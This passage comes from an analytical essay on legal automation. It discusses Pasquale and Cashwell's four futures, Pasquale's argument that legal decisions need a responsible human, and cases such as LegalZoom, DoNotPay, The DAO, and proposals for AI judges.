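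Licensing rules are another obstacle. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help New Yorkers answer debt collection lawsuits by filling in a form that asks, among other things, whether the defendant wants to invoke the doctrine of "laches." New York's ban on practicing law without a license might prohibit this help. A federal judge ruled that the First Amendment protected the volunteers, but in September 2025 an appeals court set that ruling aside because the judge had applied the wrong test. A company or charity that offered the same help through AI could face the same risk.

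Even if these problems disappeared, people would still have to read documents and make decisions. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI could increase litigation two to five times. Judges would then take longer or delegate more. Merger agreements had already grown from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016, and someone at each company has to understand them.

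Pasquale and Cashwell found most of their obstacles in the software, whereas Curl and colleagues find theirs in legal institutions. Better models reduce the software obstacles but could make the institutional ones worse by increasing the amount of legal work. Licensing is a side issue in the essay but central for Curl and colleagues. Both groups' arguments also rely on the belief that people should make certain decisions. Curl and colleagues call this a normative position, while Pasquale and Cashwell mix it with claims about what machines cannot do.

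If Curl and colleagues are right, software could do most legal tasks while clients paid as much as before. This outcome has no obvious place in the essay's grid. It would count as high automation by the amount of work software does, but it would feel much like the Status Quo to clients.

The argument about competing lawyers is weaker where there is no opponent, as with a simple will, or where one side has no help. More than 70 percent of defendants in debt collection lawsuits lose because they never respond. For many of them any competent answer would be an improvement, and the main obstacle to providing one is licensing, which states can change. Arizona relaxed its rules on who may own a law firm, and the number of businesses authorized under the new rules grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah, which had access to the same technology, ran a similar experiment but then tightened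 its requirements, and its number fell from 39 to 11.

### The Second Great Compression

The fourth future combines limited software with more regulation. Pasquale and Cashwell wrongly date the original Great Compression to 1947–1979. Goldin and Margo (1992), in *The Great Compression*, place it in the 1940s. They found that men at the 90th percentile of the wage distribution earned about 4.3 times as much as men at the 10th in 1940, and about 2.9 times as much in 1950 (the difference in log wages fell from 1.45 to 1.06).

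Goldin and Margo report that the gap then widened slightly in the 1950s and 1960s and greatly after 1970. The essay's period therefore begins when most of the compression was over. Incomes at different levels grew at similar rates for much of that period, but this mainly preserved a gap that had already narrowed.

The causes of the income compression matter more to the scenario than its dates. Goldin and Margo partly credit the Second World War and the National War Labor Board, a federal agency that controlled wages. But they attribute much of the change to rising demand for unskilled workers while the number of educated workers was growing fast. This history therefore doesn't show that regulation alone could compress incomes again.

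Pasquale and Cashwell expected new laws to work in two ways. First, the Dodd-Frank Act and the Affordable Care Act required lawyers to interpret complicated rules, for example on when banks may trade with their own money and how to compensate insurers that cover sicker customers. Policymakers might decide that such questions need human judgement. Second, stronger environmental and consumer rights would help to reverse a cycle in which companies use their profits to influence the law, which then protects those profits. Victims would win compensation and their lawyers would earn fees, giving both resources to oppose corporate influence. People who had given up on compensation would start to bring claims.

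Automation could continue outside law. Pasquale and Cashwell wanted it to make necessities such as food, energy and transportation cheaper. They also wanted machines designed with respect for workers' abilities, instead of machines that displace workers.

Enforceable rights are a more convincing route to equality than complicated rules. Banks and insurers can hire expensive lawyers to interpret complicated rules, so those rules may create a lot of legal work without doing much for people on low incomes. Enforceable rights can transfer money to people a company has harmed, if they find a lawyer and win.

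Pasquale and Cashwell concede that other policies could reach similar goals. A universal basic income might leave many disability and welfare lawyers with nothing to do, and a single-payer health system, in which one public body pays for care, might reduce the need for health lawyers. They set these options aside because "political realists in both parties" consider them extremely unlikely in the United States.

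This concession means the case for more legal work depends partly on American politics, since a country willing to adopt simpler programs could become more equal with fewer lawyers. A basic income would also be easy to automate because it has few conditions to check. A society could then combine extensive automation with a generous social policy, which neither of the essay's two high-automation futures describes.

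### Which future the authors prefer

Pasquale and Cashwell call both low-automation futures "more humane" than the Vestigial Legal Profession and the Society of Control, which they describe as "substandard." They wanted policymakers to be more critical of the latter two, and took seriously the idea that forecasting a future can help prevent it.

Pasquale and Cashwell never explicitly rank the Status Quo against the Second Great Compression, but their language favors the latter. They present the Status Quo as a possible outcome if technology disappoints, and call it "muddling." It also includes continuing deregulation, which they blame elsewhere for taking away people's rights. When they discuss the Second Great Compression, they turn to recommendations, arguing that public debate should pay much more attention to slowing down automation that controls, stigmatizes or cheats people, and that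 managers should look for ways to build on their workers' skills. They also defend this future against the charge that it involves too much central planning by replying that the other three also involve planning, by governments or companies.

### People who cannot afford a lawyer

An obvious objection is that this preference serves lawyers' interests. Pasquale, a law professor, and Cashwell favor the futures in which lawyers keep their work, and they say in a law journal that they want to warn the profession about the others. Many people, however, already have no lawyer. In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale (2019) himself cites figures from 2009 showing that lawyers dealt with fewer than a fifth of the legal problems of low-income Americans. There was one legal aid attorney for every 6,415 people poor enough to qualify, compared with one private attorney for every 429 people above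 the income limit. Legal aid programs turned away one person for every person they served.

In their concession about basic income, the authors admit that a fairer society might need fewer lawyers, which counts against a purely self-interested reading. The Second Great Compression is also a partial answer to the objection, because new rights would allow more people to win compensation, and lawyers would take cases that pay. But this does little for tenants facing eviction or people sued by debt collectors, who need a defense and may receive no award from which to pay a lawyer.

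Pasquale gave a more direct reply in the 2019 article. He generally prefers software that helps lawyers over software that replaces them, but he accepts that replacement may be "laudable" when the stakes are low and anything better is unlikely. He writes that software may be the only advice available to many people and small businesses. One of his examples is an app that helps people in Maryland seal certain criminal records. The law is fairly clear, a lawyer could do the job quickly, and many people who need it cannot afford one.

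It is not always easy to tell when the stakes are low, even with a will that looks routine. Pasquale found that in 2015 LegalZoom's estate-planning questionnaire did not mention the special rules for workplace retirement accounts. These accounts may hold much of a family's wealth, and a will often does not control who inherits them.

Pasquale's two conditions also fail to cover some of the people who most need help. Someone facing eviction or a large debt claim has a lot at stake, which counts against relying on software, but often has no lawyer available, which counts in favor of it. His rule does not determine which consideration should prevail. Whether such a person should rely on software would depend on how often it is wrong and how much worse its errors are than losing by default.

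## From the essay to "A Rule of Persons, Not Machines"

Pasquale concedes that software may replace lawyers when the stakes are low, but he argues more broadly against replacing them. In 2015 he and Cashwell mostly argued that software could not do much of lawyers' work. By 2019 he was arguing that people should keep doing some of that work even if software can do it. He developed this position in a book review and in a second paper with Cashwell.

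### The review of the Susskinds

Richard Susskind, a British writer on legal technology, and his son Daniel argued in *The Future of the Professions* that nearly all professions are heading for almost complete automation. According to Pasquale's 2016 review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, they reason that machines will watch what professionals do, record their outputs and reproduce them.

Part of his reply repeats the essay's argument about hard cases. He also repeats, almost word for word, a statement from his blog post *Four Futures of Legal Automation* that law can check or channel the effects of technology.

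His new objection is that the Susskinds reduce a professional's role to delivering expertise. Professionals also have to choose between conflicting values, as when a lawyer's duty to a client conflicts with her duty to the court. Pasquale's example, from the Affordable Care Act, is whether 25 miles, or 50, is too far to ask a patient to travel to see a gastroenterologist. A program can measure the distance, but someone has to decide how much inconvenience a health plan may fairly impose, and on whom.

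Pasquale writes that people show how important such decisions are by insisting that a human be directly responsible for them. He adds that nobody should lose benefits or go to jail "simply because a computer said yes or no." This principle would apply to an excellent computer as much as to a poor one, but he does not yet separate it from his forecast that hard cases will resist automation "for the foreseeable future."

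### Predicting judgments from word patterns

In *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism* (2018), Pasquale and Cashwell criticized a widely reported attempt to predict court decisions. Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues had trained software on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They reported that it was, on average, 79 percent accurate in identifying whether the court had found a violation.

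The software counted sequences of one to four words, kept the 2,000 most common, and grouped those that appeared in similar contexts into "topics." A standard algorithm then learned which words and topics went with a violation. Half the cases were violations, so guessing would have been right about 50 percent of the time.

The most damaging objection is that the best results relied on the court's own summary of the facts, published as part of the judgment. Judges who know how a case will end may choose and describe the facts to fit the outcome. A real forecast would have used documents written before the decision, such as the parties' filings. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the summary might not be neutral, but assumed it was similar enough to those filings.

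Pasquale and Cashwell go too far in another objection, where they suggest that with enough data about the judges' breakfasts and shirt buttons, a program might reach 79 percent accuracy by chance. Aletras and colleagues tested their program on cases it had not seen, and chance patterns usually disappear in such tests.

The 2019 article grew out of the objection that the software ignored meaning. In cases about private and family life, the most predictive topic included the words "son," "body," "result" and "russian." If the court used such a model to decide which applications to hear first, it might favor sons over daughters, or Russians over Poles, for no legal reason. An applicant could not contest the ranking because it would come with no reasons. Pasquale and Cashwell call this approach a "jurisprudence of behaviorism," after the psychologists who studied behavior as a response to stimuli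 without considering thought. The approach likewise relates briefs to rulings without considering the judge's reasoning.

Defending sentencing algorithms, an assistant attorney general in Wisconsin had said that a judge's head is a black box too. Pasquale and Cashwell reply that a judge has to explain an important decision, and that others can question the explanation and rebuke the judge for bias. They accept that prediction may improve, but say better predictions would not address their main concern that such tools threaten the legitimacy of the legal system.

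### The argument of 2019

In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale turned this concern into a general limit on automation. The writers he calls legal futurists see law as a procedure that applies rules to facts to produce a result. They think removing people would improve it, because people make mistakes and have prejudices.

His argument starts from due process, which requires reasons for a decision. The reasons have to be in language, because a person who has lost a case or a benefit cannot easily argue with a score or a line of code. They also have to come from "a responsible person," who can explain the decision and answer for it. Software cannot answer for a decision, so a system that replaces the decision-maker lacks something the law requires, however accurate it is.

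Pasquale calls such replacement substitutive automation. He prefers complementary automation, in which software helps a lawyer or official do the work better. Computer scientists similarly distinguish artificial intelligence from "intelligence augmentation."

In one of Pasquale's examples, an airline pays an insurer $10,000 a month and receives $100,000 in any month when the average oil price exceeds $90 a barrel. A program can check the price and move the money. But if the airline's payment arrives late because of a bank error and the insurer wants to cancel, Pasquale suggests that a wise programmer would let a panel of human mediators decide whether it can.

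He supports this by claiming that although no grandmaster could beat the best chess programs by the mid-2000s, a human and a machine together could beat the best machines "to this day." His source is a 2009 book, which cannot show that this was still true in 2019. The legitimacy argument does not depend on the claim, since a chess player has no right to an explanation of her opponent's move.

The distinction between complement and substitute is also not always clear. Predictive coding, for example, complements the lawyer who runs a case but replaces some of the contract lawyers who would have read the documents. For Pasquale's argument, it is more useful to ask whether someone with the power to change a decision still has to justify it.

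### Fallon's conceptions of the rule of law

Pasquale takes his account of the rule of law from the constitutional scholar Richard Fallon, who distinguished several conceptions in a 1997 article. On the historicist conception, people live under norms that a legitimate authority laid down before their case arose. On the formalist conception, law ideally consists of clear, pre-existing rules that determine the outcome.

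The Legal Process conception, which comes from an American school of thought of the mid-twentieth century, requires more. Officials must make and apply the law by fair procedures, and the law must have some connection to what is reasonable. Whoever decides a case must explain how existing legal sources lead to the result. Courts must be able to review whether officials acted fairly and rationally. (Fallon also described a substantive conception, which Pasquale leaves aside.)

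American medical privacy rules require clinics to post a notice of their privacy practices where patients can read it. Computer scientists led by Travis Breaux at Carnegie Mellon University broke such requirements down into who must act, what they must do, and for what purpose. A program could use this breakdown to check whether a clinic has posted its notice. Such a check would satisfy the historicist and formalist conceptions, because the rule existed beforehand and gives a clear answer.

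But suppose the notice is in English, which many of the patients cannot read. Someone has to decide whether the clinic has complied, explain why the wording and purpose of the rule support that answer, and let the clinic or a patient challenge it. A programmer can add the answer to the code afterwards, but the Legal Process conception also requires the explanation and the chance to object.

Fallon wanted to combine the conceptions, and Pasquale says this approach inspired him. Pasquale's conclusion still depends on treating the Legal Process requirements as essential. Someone who cares mainly about predictability could accept coded law without contradiction.

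### LegalZoom and DoNotPay

LegalZoom sells personalized legal forms. A customer answers questions, employees check the answers for consistency and completeness, and the company sends a finished document with instructions for making it legally valid. Pasquale found a gap in the company's questions about retirement accounts that a customer was unlikely to notice.

Suppose a divorced woman uses the questionnaire to leave everything to her children. Years earlier, she named her husband as the beneficiary of her retirement account and never changed the form. Her will is valid, but the account will generally go to her former husband. She has no reason to think anything is wrong, and her children find out only after her death. Pasquale compares legal advice with clothes. Anyone can see in a mirror whether a suit fits, but most people cannot tell whether a lawyer has advised them well.

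This is a good argument for caution, but a weak one for a permanent limit. LegalZoom could fix the problem by adding a question, and Pasquale expects it would once a senior enough employee heard about it. A human lawyer could also forget to ask.

DoNotPay is a better example of missing responsibility. It began as a chatbot for contesting parking tickets, and its developer claimed to have won 160,000 of about 250,000 cases. Its website described it as "just like a real lawyer." Pasquale notes that its terms of service disclaimed liability for errors and required users to cover the company's losses, including attorney's fees, if their use of the service led to a claim. American professional rules generally forbid lawyers to limit their malpractice liability in advance unless the client has independent counsel.

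The company later sold a broader subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer." In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of deceiving customers. According to the FTC, DoNotPay had not tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer or hired attorneys to check the quality of its legal features. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, as ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports. The final order, from early 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also barred the company from claiming, without evidence, that it could replace a professional service.

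The outcome supports Pasquale's suspicion of the marketing but not his principle, because the order still allowed a company with good evidence to sell software as a substitute for a lawyer. The FTC had also changed its emphasis since 2016, when its staff and the Justice Department criticized North Carolina's attempt to regulate legal software. Pasquale accused them of promoting software as a replacement for lawyers.

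### The DAO

Pasquale's most ambitious example of substitution is The DAO (short for "decentralized autonomous organization"), an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can alter it. Investors voted on what to finance, and a program held the money and carried out their votes. Such programs are called "smart contracts," and enthusiasts valued them because nobody was supposed to be able to stop or change them. The DAO raised about $160 million in ether, Ethereum's currency.

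Investors who disagreed with a vote could split off and take their share into a separate fund. The program sent the money before it had finished checking the amount it had sent. In June 2016 an attacker took more than $50 million by repeatedly requesting the same share before the check finished.

A 27-day waiting period stopped the attacker from withdrawing the money at once. In July, Ethereum's developers carried out a "hard fork," a change to the shared record that moved the money to an account from which the original investors could recover it. Pasquale calls Vitalik Buterin the main organizer of The DAO, but Buterin co-founded Ethereum, and another team built the fund. The mistake makes little difference to the argument, because people still had to intervene in a system that was promoted as making intervention impossible.

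Some enthusiasts defended the attacker because the code had allowed every step. If the code was the whole agreement, the attacker had earned the money. Anyone who called it theft had to appeal to what the investors had meant, which was not in the code, and persuade others in ordinary language. Pasquale concludes that the episode proved "the vital necessity of human governance."

The fork shows that people will override code when enough money is at stake, but Pasquale concedes that such improvised interventions do not guarantee fair procedure. Some users rejected the fork and kept the old record running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's gains remained valid.

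### What changed after 2015

*Four Futures of Legal Automation* already contained several parts of the later argument. Pasquale and Cashwell noted that due process is difficult to code and that machines need to respect workers' abilities. Pasquale reused their examples of remotely disabled cars and region-locked DVDs in 2019. They also cited Breaux's work on privacy rules and listed autonomous organizations among the more avant-garde proposals, and by 2019 Pasquale could discuss the failure of one such organization, The DAO.

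The regulation axis, however, is less prominent in the 2019 essay. Pasquale and Cashwell asked in 2015 how much law a society would choose to have, whereas Pasquale now asks whether software should complement or replace the people who apply the law, a question that arises at any level of regulation. A heavily regulated society, for example, could use software to help its officials or to replace them.

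Where regulation does come up, one example runs against the earlier essay's Vestigial Legal Profession, in which automation weakens lawyers and so keeps the law simple. American tax software seems to have had the opposite effect. Pasquale cites the legal scholar Lawrence Zelenak, who argues that Congress used to avoid complicated calculations because ordinary taxpayers had to do them on paper, but could add more once software did the arithmetic. The maker of TurboTax, not the legal profession, defended this complexity by lobbying against a proposal to let the government calculate simple returns itself.

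Better software could disprove the essay's forecast that hard cases would resist automation "for an extended period of time," but not the later claim about legitimacy, which is moral and legal. Pasquale carried that later claim into his 2020 book *New Laws of Robotics*. Its first law, according to *Humanizing Automation* in Issues in Science and Technology, is that AI should complement professionals and not replace them.

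### What language models change

The forecast has held up least well. In a note to their 2018 paper, Pasquale and Cashwell quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had said that a machine would understand language when it could read a paragraph and answer any question about it in a reasonable way. "We are still far from that," he said in 2016. Language models now do this routinely. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, writes that these models can read the briefs in an appeal, analyze the issues and competently draft an opinion.

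Pasquale's 2019 article contains many technical claims of this sort. He wrote, for example, that experts could almost never reduce their knowledge to rules a machine could apply, but language models work without such rules.

Reliability is still a problem. In Stanford Law School's *Law Clerk vs. AI?*, Daniel Ho, who has studied hallucinations in legal AI, responds to a courthouse test of the technology by calling it "playing Russian roulette with the law." But this objection is to the software's mistakes, so it would weaken as they became rarer.

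The legitimacy argument has held up better, though language models have weakened it. In 2019, the requirement to give reasons in language excluded most legal software, which produced scores or carried out fixed rules. A language model can now write reasons as fluent as a judge's, so the argument depends almost entirely on the requirement that a responsible person give them.

There are still grounds for that requirement. A model's written reasons may not describe how it reached its answer, so a litigant could refute them all without addressing the real cause of the decision. Human judges may rationalize too, but they can be required to defend their rulings in public and can face consequences for misconduct.

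Pasquale's argument is harder to apply when a judge signs a decision that a model has written. The model complements her work if she studies the case and would change the result if she disagreed. But a judge who approves a hundred drafts a day without reading them is only nominally responsible for the decisions. Pasquale's argument requires more than a signature, but he does not say how much review is enough.

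### The case for AI judges

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that people should judge an AI by its output rather than its method. He proposes a contest in which a program and, for example, ten average human judges write opinions in the same cases. A panel of experts evaluates the opinions without knowing who wrote which. If the program does at least as well as the average human, and its developers can protect it from hacking, Volokh thinks society should in principle accept it as a judge.

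Volokh's standard for AI judges is persuasion. A program that can write persuasive briefs could write the best argument for each possible result and then choose the most persuasive. Volokh reasons that if the experts find that opinion convincing, they have concluded that its result is correct. He treats fact-finding separately, because persuasive writing is a poor test of whether a witness told the truth. He said in a lecture, reported in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), that it would be hard to justify preferring judges "who are proven to produce a worse work product." An AI judge would also be cheaper and faster, which could help litigants who cannot afford a long case.

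Volokh agrees with Pasquale that an AI judge would have to give explanatory opinions, because results alone would not be credible. They differ over whether a person must take responsibility for those opinions. The FTC's complaint against DoNotPay is closer to Volokh's view, since the agency faulted the company for not comparing its product with human lawyers.

Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, goes further and imagines a new democracy in 2030 in which human legislators write the laws and a state language model called Judge.AI applies them. People can also ask the model for an advisory opinion before they act. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who hold that judges should follow the words of a statute, must welcome this system if they mean what they say.

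Rebecca Roiphe, a law professor who favorably reviewed a draft of Pasquale's article for Jotwell in 2018, would reject his premise. She writes that legal futurists rely on a formalist idea of law that scholars debunked more than a century ago, and that automation only moves human choices from lawyers to programmers. But many American judges are textualists, so the dispute over formalism is not settled. She also overstates Pasquale's evidence when she writes that LegalZoom's wills left many people without provisions for their retirement accounts. He showed only that the questionnaire did not cover those accounts, and a customer might already have named the right person on the account's own form.

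Volokh's test has a weakness that does not depend on any theory of law. The experts approve the program for its general performance, but a losing party wants to dispute the decision in her own case. She may know that the opinion, however persuasive, is wrong about what happened to her.

A right of appeal to a human court would give her someone to persuade, and would meet several of Fallon's requirements. The remaining disagreement would be over whether a person must make the first decision or only be available to correct it. This matters most to people whose corrections would come late, as they did for the victims of Robodebt and Michigan's fraud-detection software.
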